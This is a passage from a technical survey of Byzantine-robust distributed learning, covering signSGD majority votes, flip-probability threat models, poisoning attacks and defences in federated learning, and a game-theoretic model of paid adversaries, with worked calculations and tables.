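| $q$ | An attacker of this strength | Limit on $B/M$ | Limit on $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Estimates the sign as well as an honest worker and reverses it two times in three | 3 | 75% |
| 0.8 | Estimates the sign as well as an honest worker and always reverses it | 1 | 50% |
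| 1 | Knows the true sign and always votes against it | 0.6 | 37.5% |

With 100 honest workers, the vote can tolerate almost 300 of the weakest attackers in the table but fewer than 60 of the strongest.

Workers that toss coins have $q = 1/2$ and do not reduce the average lead, but they make the result noisier. If 300 of them join 100 honest workers with $p = 0.8$, the majority is wrong about once in 1,000 votes, and if 3,000 join, it is wrong about 14% of the time. The limits in the table apply as the number of workers grows and the ratio $B/M$ stays fixed.

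### Flipped bits in sensor networks

Engineers used flip probabilities for sensor networks before anyone applied them to signSGD. In distributed detection, many sensors watch for the same event, such as a transmission on a radio channel. Each sensor sends a one-bit report to a fusion centre, which combines the bits into a final decision, much as the server in signSGD combines signs.

Researchers have made different assumptions about what a compromised sensor knows. Marano, Matta and Tong (2009), in *Distributed Detection in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, assumed that it knows whether the event being detected has happened. The attacker in *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013) knows less. It intercepts a sensor's decision, which may be mistaken, and sends the fusion centre a false one instead. The same paper acknowledges that Byzantine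 attacks can in general take any form, but considers only falsified data. Vempaty, Tong and Varshney (2013) reviewed the research on such data falsification attacks in *Distributed Inference with Byzantine Data*.

The sensor literature also has its own measure of a successful attack. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) gives the minimum attacking power that "blinds" the fusion centre, which means that the sensors' bits no longer help it to detect anything. A simplified version shows how this relates to majority votes. Suppose honest sensors are right with probability $p$, whether or not the event has happened, and the fusion centre can't tell which sensors the attacker controls. A report from a randomly chosen sensor is then correct with probability

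$$(1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,(1-q).$$

When this equals one half, the report is no better than a coin toss. Solving for $\alpha$ gives

$$\alpha = \frac{2p-1}{2(p+q-1)},$$

which is the same limit as for the majority vote, written as a fraction of all workers. If $p = 0.8$, attackers who know the truth need 37.5% of the sensors to blind the fusion centre. Attackers who can only reverse a sensor's own decision have $q = p$ and need half.

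### Blind multiplicative adversaries

Bernstein and colleagues studied attackers of the weaker kind in their 2018 paper on majority votes. Their blind multiplicative adversary multiplies each coordinate of its gradient estimate by a number chosen in advance. They give three examples, and each has a simple flip probability:

- An adversary that rescales its estimate by positive numbers sends the same signs as before, so $q = 1-p$, as for an honest worker.
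- An adversary that randomises the sign of each coordinate has $q = 1/2$.
- An adversary that inverts its estimate is wrong whenever the estimate was right, so $q = p$.

The only choice that matters is therefore whether to reverse the sign. If the adversary reverses it with probability $r$, decided in advance, then

$$q = (1-r)(1-p) + rp = (1-p) + r(2p-1).$$

This grows with $r$ and reaches its maximum, $q = p$, at $r = 1$. Bernstein and colleagues prove that inverting is the worst a blind adversary can do, and then analyse only that case.

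The proof requires the adversary to choose its multipliers without seeing its estimate. If it saw the estimate first, it could choose multipliers that made it always send +1. It would then be wrong with certainty on every coordinate with a negative gradient, even though it had learned nothing about the true signs.

In the convergence bound behind the limit of one half for blind adversaries, the factor $C$ that measured the effect of the strongest attackers becomes $1/(1-2\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the adversaries' share of the workers. The factor is 2 when that share is a quarter, 5 at 40% and 10 at 45%. So blind adversaries slow training at 45% but don't stop it, while always-wrong attackers would win the vote at that share even if honest workers were right 90% of the time.

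Bernstein and colleagues write that their adversarial model is "not the most general" and present it as a model of network faults. To test it, they trained the image classifier resnet50 on ImageNet with seven machines, some of which reversed the signs they sent. The classifier still learned when three of the seven machines did this, the largest minority possible, though training was slightly unstable until the researchers lowered the learning rate.

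### A flip probability for every attacker, coordinate and round

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Sign-Based Gradient Descent With Heterogeneous Data*, turned the flip probability into a general threat model. Each attacker $j$ estimates the gradient by the same procedure as the honest workers, then sends the wrong sign on coordinate $i$ in round $t$ with probability $q_{j,i}^{(t)}$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The model does not specify how the attacker achieves this probability.

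Their Theorem 4 gives a condition under which the majority on a coordinate is wrong less than half the time, which is enough for convergence in their analysis. (Jin and colleagues use $p$ for the chance of a wrong sign. The formulas here keep $p$ for the chance of a correct one.) The condition is that some positive number $a$ satisfies

$$\left[e^{a}q + e^{-a}(1-q)\right]^{B}\left[e^{a}(1-p) + e^{-a}p\right]^{M} < \frac{1}{2}.$$

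This comes from counting each wrong vote as +1 and each correct vote as −1, with total $W$. The majority fails when $W \ge 0$, and then $e^{aW}$ is at least 1, so the probability of failure is at most the average of $e^{aW}$. If the workers vote independently, that average is a product with one factor per worker, which gives the left-hand side.

At $a = 0$ the product equals 1 and has slope $B(2q-1) - M(2p-1)$. When $B/M$ is below its limit, this slope is negative, so a small positive $a$ makes the product less than 1. If $M$ and $B$ grow in proportion, the product becomes a number below 1 raised to an increasing power, so it approaches zero. This explains the large-$M$ limit, which Jin and colleagues found by evaluating the condition numerically.

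This theorem depends only on the averages of $p$ and $q$ over the workers, because the product is largest when all honest workers have the same accuracy and all attackers have the same flip probability. If half the attackers always vote wrong and the other half toss coins, the group is treated as having $q = 0.75$. With honest workers at $p = 0.8$, the limit on $B/M$ is then 1.2.

Corollary 2 covers $q = 1$, which Jin and colleagues call the worst case. It requires the number of attackers to be below $(2p-1)M$ and Theorem 4's condition to hold with the best choice of $a$. The second requirement makes the guarantee conservative when there are few workers. With $p = 0.8$ and 10 honest workers, the corollary guarantees safety against two attackers, although five are tolerable by an exact count of the votes. With 100 honest workers the figures are 50 and 59, and with 1,000 they are 569 and 599.

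Jin and colleagues also define an attacker of "average capability", whose flip probability equals the honest workers' sign accuracy ($q = p$). One example is a worker that estimates the sign as well as the average honest worker and sends the opposite. The limit on $B/M$ is then 1, so attackers can make up almost half of all workers. Jin and colleagues describe the adversaries of Bernstein and colleagues as having average capability. This is true of adversaries that invert their estimates, but those that rescale or randomise their estimates are weaker.

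A test of the theory minimised an artificial function with ten variables, using nine attackers of average capability for every ten honest workers. The majority was wrong less often as the number of workers grew. The related test of honest workers' accuracy computed the exact gradient and then generated the workers' signs from chosen error rates. Such a test can confirm the vote counting, but not that real attackers behave this way.

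The 2021 revision of an earlier preprint, *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2020), assumed a stronger attacker. Every attacker knew the average of all the honest workers' gradients and always sent the opposite signs. That average is far more accurate than one worker's estimate. If 31 honest workers draw from the same data, with Gaussian noise and $p = 0.8$, the average has the wrong sign in fewer than two cases in a million. The preprint's attackers therefore had a flip probability of almost exactly 1, which is a single point on the scale that the 2024 paper introduced.

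### Honest workers with different data

The sign accuracy $p$ can be low even if the honest workers make no random errors, because their data may differ. Suppose three honest workers compute exact gradients of −1, −1 and +5 on their own data. The average is +1, but the majority votes −1. Adding more workers with data in the same proportions doesn't help.

Jin and colleagues designed a remedy called sto-sign, in which workers randomise their votes according to the size of their gradients. A worker whose gradient is $g$ sends +1 with probability

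$$\frac{b+g}{2b}$$

and −1 otherwise, where $b$ is at least as large as any worker's gradient in absolute value. With $b = 5$, the three workers send +1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 1. The third worker always votes correctly, and at least one of the others joins it 64% of the time, so the majority is now right more often than not.

The cost is a lower tolerance for attackers. The three workers' average accuracy is only 0.6, so their average lead is 0.6 votes, and a single always-wrong attacker more than cancels it. In general, the first requirement of Corollary 2 becomes

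$$B < \frac{\left|\sum_m g_m\right|}{b}.$$

If all honest workers hold the same data and compute exact gradients, they can set $b$ equal to the gradient's size, and the vote tolerates $M-1$ attackers. The more their gradients differ, the fewer attackers the vote can tolerate. Raising $b$ makes the votes more random and lowers that number further.

Jin and colleagues tested sto-sign on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 31 honest workers, each holding images from only one of ten categories. Ordinary signSGD essentially failed here even without attackers. With sto-sign, accuracy fell as they added attackers that reversed the signs of their gradients, and it fell faster for larger $b$, as the formula predicts. The attackers were stronger on MNIST, where they computed gradients on the whole training set before reversing them, which puts them close to $q = 1$. On CIFAR-10 they used samples of only 32 images.

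Other attacks tested on CIFAR-10 included sending the signs of random Gaussian vectors. Random signs did less damage than reversed signs, whether the attackers drew their vectors separately or all used the same one. We would expect this from the graded measure, since random signs are wrong half the time on average.

In a further variant, error feedback, the server stores the difference between the average vote and the update it sends out, and adds it to the next round's votes. Jin and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for this variant, which tolerates any number of attackers below the large-$M$ limit even with few workers. In their experiments it learned better than sto-sign alone when nobody attacked, but worse with one attacker on MNIST and with six on CIFAR-10. They suggest that wrong majorities become more common as gradients shrink, and that the stored differences carry the mistakes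 into later rounds.

### Learning from workers that lie consistently

The methods so far count every vote equally. *SignSGD with Federated Defense* (Park and Lee, 2024) lets the server weight votes by each worker's past record. Its attackers can't see the honest workers' data. Each attacker computes its own gradient signs and reverses each one with probability $r$, as in the formula for blind adversaries. This probability differs from $q$, the chance that the attacker sends the wrong sign.

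Suppose a worker sends the wrong sign with probability $e$, and +1 and −1 are equally likely to be the true sign. If the worker votes +1, then +1 is $(1-e)/e$ times as likely as −1. With independent votes, the server can multiply these ratios, or equivalently add their logarithms. The best rule is therefore a weighted vote in which the worker's weight is

$$w = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

A worker that is wrong 20% of the time has a weight of 1.39, and one that is wrong 80% of the time has a weight of −1.39, so the server counts the second worker's +1 as evidence for −1. Each worker's vote carries about 0.28 bits of information about the true sign. When $r = 1/2$, a worker is wrong half the time however accurate its own estimate was, so its weight is zero and its vote carries no information.

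The next table compares the two kinds of vote for three honest workers with $p = 0.8$ and two attackers. It assumes that the server knows everyone's error rate.

| Attackers' $q$ | Ordinary majority is right | Weighted majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 65% | 94% |
| 1 | 51% | 100% |

As $q$ rises, attackers do more damage under the ordinary vote but less under the weighted vote. At $q = 0.8$, the server would be right 90% of the time if it ignored the two attackers, and reversing their votes adds another four percentage points. At $q = 1$, it can get the true sign by reversing either attacker's vote.

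*Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (2015) had already shown a similar effect in sensor networks, where attackers who always reverse a sensor's decision don't necessarily do the most damage to the fusion centre.

In practice the server doesn't know the error rates and has to estimate them from its own past verdicts:

1. All workers start with equal weights.
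2. After each round, the server counts how often each worker has disagreed with the weighted majority. During an initial phase it pools the counts over all coordinates.
3. It converts each worker's rate of disagreement into a weight for the next vote.
4. After the initial phase, which lasted 50 to 500 rounds in the experiments, it updates a separate rate for every coordinate.

The estimates are useful only if the server's verdicts are mostly right. If constant flippers outnumber equally accurate honest workers, the server will learn to reverse the honest votes.

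Park and Lee bound the probability of a wrong verdict. With exact weights, the bound is

$$\exp\left[-\sum_m \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2}-e_m\right)\ln\frac{1-e_m}{e_m}\right],$$

where the sum runs over all workers, including attackers. Replacing $e_m$ with $1-e_m$ changes the sign of both factors, so a worker that always reverses its sign contributes as much as it did when it was honest. A worker with $r = 1/2$ contributes nothing. For 15 workers whose own estimates are wrong 20% of the time, the bound is 4.4%. It stays there if six of them always reverse their signs, but rises to 15% if those six reverse them at random.

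Park and Lee conclude that the convergence rate doesn't depend on the number of adversarial workers, as long as honest workers outnumber them. But their proof assumes, without showing, that the server's counting keeps the estimated weights within a fixed ratio of the true ones. At $r = 1/2$ the true weight is zero, so any nonzero estimate breaks this assumption. The convergence bound also depends on the highest probability of a wrong decision on any coordinate in any round. As gradients shrink, honest votes become nearly random, and the bound can become very large.

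The experiments support the main prediction. Park and Lee trained image classifiers with 15 workers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When the attackers always reversed their signs, the ordinary vote's accuracy fell sharply as their number grew. The weighted vote stayed almost as accurate as without attackers while the attackers were in the minority, but failed when they made up nine of the 15 workers.

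With $r = 1/2$, both methods declined gradually, and both could still learn when 12 of the 15 workers were attackers. When Park and Lee varied $r$ with six attackers, the ordinary vote did worst at $r = 1$. The weighted vote did equally well at the two extremes and worst at $r = 1/2$, though the loss of accuracy there was small.

They also compared their method with three other variants of signSGD, again with six attackers that always reversed their signs. The weighted vote was more accurate than a variant in which workers add noise to their gradients, a version of sto-sign that gives suspected workers a weight of zero, and the overlapping-data method of Sohn and colleagues. Accuracy fell when the server used unweighted votes during the initial phase or kept that phase to only ten rounds.

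In all these tests, the attackers and their flip parameters stayed fixed. Suppose instead that an attacker reverses its signs for 200 rounds and then votes honestly, with $p = 0.8$. The server averages over the whole history, so it would keep reversing the attacker's mostly correct votes for about another 200 rounds, though with less and less weight.

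## The case for attackers who know or can do less

The attacker in the last example, who behaves badly for 200 rounds and then honestly, must control a worker's training software throughout the run. Most people with a motive to spoil a model have far less access. Some researchers therefore want designers to start from the deployment and ask how many machines an attacker could take over, and what the attacker could see and change on them.

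An attacker may be unable to see the honest messages, its workers may be unable to communicate with each other, or it may be able to corrupt training data but not the messages themselves. A guarantee against the strongest attacker covers all these weaker ones. In practice, it matters how much less damage they can do, because a designer who can expect less damage can often use a simpler or more accurate rule. An attacker may also maximise something other than damage, such as its earnings.

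### How many phones can an attacker control?

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses federated learning to predict the next word and has about a billion installations. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, point out that leading attacks assume the attacker controls up to 25% of clients, which for Gboard would mean 250 million phones. Defences assume the attacker controls up to 50%.

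Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two kinds of attacker practical. A data poisoning attacker corrupts data before training starts, without seeing the model. A model poisoning attacker controls some devices, sees the model they receive and adjusts the messages they send as training proceeds. The table shows test accuracy when the server uses a plain average. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters and Purchase contains shopping records.

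| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call this "highly robust" and say it contradicts earlier claims that even one compromised client can defeat an average. I think they overstate the result. A loss of ten percentage points is large when only one client in 10,000 is compromised. The experiments also tested only particular attacks, which give a lower bound on the worst damage, whereas Blanchard and colleagues proved what a single unrestricted worker can do to an average.

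Still, the server has some protection because it picks only some of the clients in each round. If it picks 100 at random and one client in 10,000 is compromised, about 99% of rounds include no attacker. An attacker that gets picked could still ruin the model with one enormous update, but the server can prevent this with little computation by shortening any update that exceeds a fixed length, a defence called norm-bounding. With 1% of clients compromised, attacks on robust rules reduced accuracy by less than 1% in most settings, and norm-bounding protected the model as well as more elaborate rules did.

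Planning for far more attackers can reduce accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the accuracy of aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients whose data differed. The plain average, norm-bounding and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6%, MultiKrum 86.2%, Bulyan 81.1%, Krum 46.9% and signSGD with majority vote 35.1%. A designer who chose majority vote for its tolerance of attackers would lose more accuracy than any attack in the table caused.

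In federated systems with at most about a hundred clients, such as banks or hospitals, data poisoning had no effect even on a plain average. Shejwalkar and colleagues also think model poisoning is unlikely there, because contracts bind the clients and professionals maintain their software, but they don't test this claim.

### A defence that says what it doesn't cover

Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, defend against one attack only. The attacker may change the labels in its own data, for example by marking every 0 as a 1, but it can't alter the training code or the resulting update. The defence works as follows:

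1. A protected program on each client tests the current model on the client's own labelled data.
2. The client sends the accuracy to the server along with its update.
3. The server lowers its trust in clients with below-average accuracy and raises it for the others.
4. It excludes a client after six rounds of very low trust.

Suppose 40% of clients have swapped all their labels, and the model correctly classifies 97% of correctly labelled images. Its predictions will match almost none of the swapped labels, so the average reported accuracy across clients is about 58%. The attackers report accuracies about 58 points below that average, and the honest clients about 39 points above it.

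In tests where 40% of clients were attackers, the server identified all of them without excluding an honest client, within 11 rounds on MNIST and 18 on CIFAR-10. When MNIST clients had similar data, mean accuracy over the run was 97.1%, compared with 51.9% when the server simply averaged the updates. MultiKrum did slightly better at 97.5%, but took about five times as long to combine the updates.

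Rahman and colleagues say that a client able to falsify its accuracy figure would escape detection, and that the protected program needs something like trusted hardware. They also warn that attackers who swap only some of their labels might stay above the trust threshold, and they claim no protection against arbitrary Byzantine behaviour. An engineer can check whether a planned deployment meets these conditions. The share of attackers in their tests is less realistic, at 400 times the share in Shejwalkar and colleagues' data-poisoning experiments.

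### Without the honest messages

By 2019, researchers had claimed that several defences could withstand omniscient attackers. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers with less knowledge could get past these defences. Its attackers see only the data of the workers they control, but they coordinate fully and all send the same message. That message differs from a typical honest one by a small amount in each of many parameters.

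Baruch and colleagues split the training data among 51 workers. On CIFAR-10, their model reached 59.6% accuracy without attackers. The table shows the accuracy losses when attackers controlled 20% of the workers. The published losses must be relative, since accuracy can't fall by 66 points from 59.6%. The last column converts them.

| Aggregation rule | Relative loss of accuracy | Approximate accuracy left |
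|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Krum lost a third of its accuracy even when attackers controlled only 5% of the workers. On MNIST, with attackers controlling 24% of the workers, the attack reduced accuracy under every rule, and Krum again did worst.

These attackers did not need to see the honest messages because all workers drew their data from the same source, so the attackers could use their own data to estimate roughly what honest workers would send. Ten workers can estimate an honest average to within about $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ standard deviations, which is smaller than the shift of one standard deviation that the CIFAR-10 attack applied to each parameter. Such estimates are less accurate when clients' data differ, as they usually do on phones.

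The plain average did best in this test because the honest workers' messages diluted the attack. If a fifth of the workers shift their messages by one standard deviation, the average moves by only 0.2 standard deviations. One enormous message would have moved it much farther, so the ranking of the rules depends on the attack.

Baruch and colleagues show that a defence can fail badly against attackers who never see an honest message. They didn't compare these attackers with omniscient ones, so their results don't measure how much the missing knowledge reduced the damage.

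### Without coordination

Attackers can make up for missing knowledge by coordinating, as those of Mengoli and colleagues did when they pooled their estimates of the true signs. This requires a communication channel between the compromised machines, which would be hard to maintain and easy to notice with 200,000 phones. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) therefore studies attackers who never communicate. Each attacker has only its own data, its own training code and the models the server sends out, and doesn't know which defence the server uses.

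They tested this attack on six datasets, with 20% of clients malicious, and compared it with existing attacks. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the server lost on two of the datasets. The colluding column gives the loss from the most damaging of four attacks that share information among compromised clients. The defence FLAME groups similar updates and adds noise. FLTrust, another defence, compares updates with one the server computes on a small trusted dataset.

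| Server's rule | MNIST, no collusion | MNIST, colluding | CIFAR-10, no collusion | CIFAR-10, colluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.4 | 85.2 | 76.5 | 72.2 |
| Median | 12.2 | 14.3 | 26.1 | 34.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 21.3 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| MultiKrum | 12.5 | 11.9 | 21.9 | 22.4 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 8.7 |

A colluding attack did more damage than Mouri and colleagues' attack in seven of these twelve comparisons, although they say theirs outperforms the existing ones. In five of the seven, the colluding attack was Fang and colleagues', in which the attacker also knows the server's rule.

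The comparison doesn't show how much attackers lose when they can't collude. Colluding attackers could always ignore their communication channel and run the non-colluding attack, so the strongest colluding attack must do at least as much damage. Where the non-colluding attack does more damage, as it does by 45 points against FLAME on MNIST, the colluding attacks tested were not the strongest possible. To measure how much collusion helps, researchers would have to compare the strongest attacks they can find with and without communication.

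The attackers in *XFED* also keep one form of coordination. In the scenario Mouri and colleagues describe, the same malware infects every device, so all the attackers follow a plan made in advance. They receive the same models from the server and lack only the ability to share private information during training.

Mouri and colleagues reject Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that a plain average is enough in practice, but the two groups tested very different shares of attackers. Mouri and colleagues report that 5% of clients were enough to break five defences on MNIST, while Shejwalkar and colleagues tested the plain average with at most 0.1% of clients malicious. The disagreement is largely about whether malware could reach 5% of devices unnoticed.

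### When attackers can only change the data

A data poisoner follows the training protocol but uses corrupted data. Every such attack is also a possible Byzantine attack, as the survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) notes, because a Byzantine worker can train on the same corrupted data and send the result. In experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues, model poisoners did more damage than data poisoners who controlled ten times as many clients.

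Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) that poisoning data can nevertheless be as powerful as sending false gradients. They studied personalised federated learning, where each participant gets its own model but also learns from the others. They assumed that a participant with enough honest data will, with high probability, get a model close to the one its data support. A data poisoner can then reproduce the effect of any false gradients, roughly speaking because a system that learns reliably from whatever data a participant provides will also learn from invented data.

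Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, found a difference between the two attackers by looking at generalisation, which is how well a model performs on data it hasn't seen. They measured how much the trained model depends on any single honest example. Let $S$ and $S'$ be two sets of honest training data that differ in one example, and let $\mathcal{A}(S)$ be the model that training produces from $S$. Training is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if, for every such pair,

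$$\sup_z \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\mathcal{A}(S); z) - \ell(\mathcal{A}(S'); z)\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\ell(\cdot\,; z)$ is the loss on an example $z$. The average gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data is then at most $\varepsilon$.

Misbehaving workers increase $\varepsilon$. For bowl-shaped (convex) losses, the increase is proportional to the number of training steps and to a factor that depends on the attacker:

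$$\text{data poisoning: } \Theta\!\left(\frac{B}{M}\right), \qquad \text{Byzantine workers: } \Omega\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{B}{M-B}}\right).$$

Here $\Theta$ means that Boudou and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant, and $\Omega$ means that they prove only a lower bound. With 15 workers, the two expressions are 0.5 and 1 for five attackers, and 0.88 and 2.65 for seven. The Byzantine bound applies only when attackers make up at least a third of the workers. Below a third, the gap remains unproved, although Byzantine workers also did more damage there in a simulation with 15 workers.

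The bounds apply to a rule called SMEA, which averages the $M$ gradients that agree best with one another. An example with three workers, one of them an attacker, shows where the gap comes from. With one parameter, SMEA averages the two closest values. Suppose the loss keeps the gradients from any valid data between −1 and 1.

Suppose the honest workers have gradients of 0 and −1, and a data poisoner chooses data with a gradient of 0.99. The closest pair is 0 and 0.99, and their average is 0.495. If one of the first worker's ten examples is changed so that that worker's gradient becomes −0.1, the closest pair becomes −0.1 and −1, and their average is −0.55. Changing one example has reversed the direction of training, so data poisoning does make training unstable, but the average always stays between −1 and 1.

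A Byzantine worker can send values outside that range. If the honest workers send 1 and −1, it can send 2. SMEA then averages 1 and 2 and gets 1.5, which no data poisoner could achieve. The Byzantine worker can also react to what it sees. If a change in one honest example turns the 1 into 0.9, it can send a very large number instead, which SMEA discards, leaving an average of −0.05. Changing that one example therefore determines whether the parameter moves quickly or barely moves. A data poisoner can't react like this because it has to choose its data before training begins.

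Boudou and colleagues also construct a case in which this instability directly worsens performance on new data. In that case, Byzantine workers can cause a larger generalisation error than any data poisoner, by a factor of the order of $M/\sqrt{B(M-B)}$. This expression equals 2 when a third of the workers are attackers and about 3 when seven of 15 are.

These results are compatible with the earlier equivalence because the assumptions differ. According to Boudou and colleagues, the 2022 proof applies only to training with a plain average. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) does cover robust rules and also finds that the two attackers cause similar errors. But its honest workers draw fresh data in every round, whereas the workers of Boudou and colleagues reuse data collected before training. Boudou and colleagues agree that both attackers can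 do similar damage to the loss on the training data. The attackers differ only in how much they harm the model's ability to generalise from a fixed dataset.

If data poisoning is less harmful, a designer may want to limit attackers to it. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a worker prove that its update comes from data it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. The server would still need a robust rule, because the data could be false.

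### Attackers who want to be paid

All the attackers so far want to do as much damage as possible. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) studies adversaries who earn money only when the system accepts their work. Its setting is decentralised machine learning, where a program on a blockchain pays strangers to do calculations too heavy for the blockchain itself. This program, called the data collector, may be unable to ensure that most of the strangers are honest.

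The game for a single number $u$ goes like this:

1. The collector announces a threshold $\eta$.
2. The adversary sees the threshold and chooses how to distribute its errors.
3. Honest nodes send $u$ plus a random error between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. The adversary sends $u$ plus an error of its own.
4. The collector accepts the reports if the highest and lowest differ by at most $\eta\Delta$. Otherwise it rejects them all.
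5. If it accepts, its estimate is the midpoint between the highest and lowest reports.

Write PA for the probability of acceptance and MSE for the mean squared error of accepted estimates. Both sides want a high PA. The collector wants a low MSE, while the adversary wants a high one. In one example, with $\Delta = 1$, one honest node and one adversary, their utilities are

$$U_{\text{adversary}} = \log \text{MSE} + \tfrac{3}{4}\log \text{PA}, \qquad U_{\text{collector}} = -\text{MSE} + 25\,\text{PA}.$$

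Two honest reports never differ by more than 2, so $\eta = 2$ may look like the natural threshold. The table compares it with the collector's best threshold when the adversary plays its best response.

| Threshold $\eta$ | PA | MSE | Collector's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 2.10 | 7.2 |
| 6.75 | 0.81 | 10.07 | 10.1 |

The collector does better by being more tolerant. It gets an answer 81% of the time even though half the nodes are adversarial, which is too many for any majority vote to give a guarantee. The answers are poor, however, with a typical error of $\sqrt{10.07} \approx 3.2$, more than three times the largest error an honest node can make.

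The result also depends on the adversary's motive. A saboteur could send an absurd number every time, so the collector would never accept anything. The adversary in the example avoids this because its utility includes $\log \text{PA}$, which falls without limit as PA approaches zero. A competitor who profits from an outage would have a different utility function.

Some of the framework's other results are more reassuring. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues show that an adversary gains nothing by adding more nodes, so the outcome depends on the number of honest nodes, not their share of the total. *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2026) shows that the adversary also gains nothing by adapting its errors to the true value $u$. Because every report is $u$ plus an error, the spread of the reports and the error of their midpoint depend only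 on the errors.

Their adversary can't see the honest errors, and this limit is important. Suppose it could see the honest node's error $e$ when the threshold is 2. It could choose an error exactly 2 away from $e$, on the side that pushes the midpoint farther from $u$. The collector would accept every time, and the estimate would be off by $|e| + 1$, which gives

$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\big[(|e|+1)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{3} + 1 + 1 \approx 2.33.$$

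PA would rise from 0.37 to 1, and MSE would rise slightly. As in the bit game, the attacker benefits from seeing a random draw before it acts.

The collector also needs to know the adversary's utility function to choose the best threshold. Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali describe later work in which the collector learns a good threshold from repeated interactions. They also describe a version for training a model over many rounds.

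### Is it safe to rely on secrecy?

Researchers who favor worst-case models can accept these findings and still refuse to base a guarantee on what the attacker doesn't know. An insider or a stolen server log could reveal the honest gradients, perhaps without anyone noticing, and a theorem that assumed secrecy would then no longer apply. Cryptographers have a similar rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires a cipher to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A dataset is harder to replace after a leak than a key is.

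Secrecy can also fail without a leak, because attackers may be able to estimate the honest average from their own data. They did this in the attack by Baruch and colleagues, and El Mhamdi and colleagues had pointed out the same possibility for their attack. Secrecy better protects individual random draws, such as the honest nodes' errors in the game of coding, because an attacker can't infer these from its own data.

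This objection is weaker when the designer enforces a limit on the attacker instead of assuming one. Message signatures, trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs restrict what an attacker can send. These mechanisms can also fail, but engineers can inspect and test them, which they can't do with an unknown attacker's knowledge.

Worst-case guarantees also depend on one feature of the deployment, the number of attackers. If malware infected 30% of the clients, Bulyan would have no guarantee, even though it was designed for omniscient attackers.

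## Whether a flip probability can describe a Byzantine attacker

A flip probability describes what attackers do, whereas a limit on their number leaves each one free to do anything. Jin and colleagues (2024) claim resilience to Byzantine attackers, yet describe each attacker by the probability $q$ that it sends the wrong sign. Mengoli and colleagues call this "inconsistent with the fact that Byzantine attackers are by definition arbitrary, omniscient", and add that such attackers may know what the designer predicts about them.

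They also object that Jin and colleagues don't define omniscience or the strongest damage, don't address cooperation, and let attackers estimate gradients the same way honest workers do. The objection about cooperation matters most.

### Every attacker has a flip probability

An attacker that behaves arbitrarily still has a flip probability. The honest workers draw random samples, so an attacker sends the wrong sign with some probability even if its strategy is deterministic. An attacker that always votes +1, for example, has a flip probability of 1 on coordinates where the true gradient is negative and 0 where it is positive. Jin and colleagues let the flip probability $q$ take any value from 0 to 1 and vary between attackers, coordinates and rounds. This range covers every strategy, so it doesn't restrict what an attacker may send.

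However, the designer doesn't know $q$ in advance, and attackers can exploit a guess. Suppose there are seven honest workers with $p = 0.8$, and the designer expects attackers to invert their own equally accurate estimates, so that $q = 0.8$. With six such attackers the majority is wrong 41.3% of the time. This is below the one half that the convergence proof requires, so the designer decides that six attackers are tolerable. But if the attackers know the true signs and always vote against them, the majority is wrong 79.0% of the time. Mengoli and colleagues are right about this use of $q$.

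A flip probability only partly describes omniscience. An attacker that inverts an estimate as accurate as an honest worker's has $q = p$, so it needs better information to reach $q = 1$. The attackers in the 2020 preprint by Jin and colleagues had such information, but the 2024 paper does not say where an attacker would get it.

An attacker that knows the honest votes can use them to choose when to vote wrong, but $q$ measures only how often it does so.

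### Eleven workers

A small example, which is a new calculation and not taken from either paper, shows how much the timing matters. Seven honest workers have $p = 0.8$, there are four attackers, and all workers' gradient estimates are independent. The server needs six correct votes out of eleven. The number $Z$ of correct honest votes follows a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr[Z = k] = \binom{7}{k}\, 0.8^k\, 0.2^{7-k}.$$

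| $k$ | $\Pr[Z = k]$ | $\Pr[Z \le k]$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.0043 | 0.0047 |
| 3 | 0.0287 | 0.0333 |
| 4 | 0.1147 | 0.1480 |
| 5 | 0.2753 | 0.4233 |
| 6 | 0.3670 | 0.7903 |
| 7 | 0.2097 | 1 |

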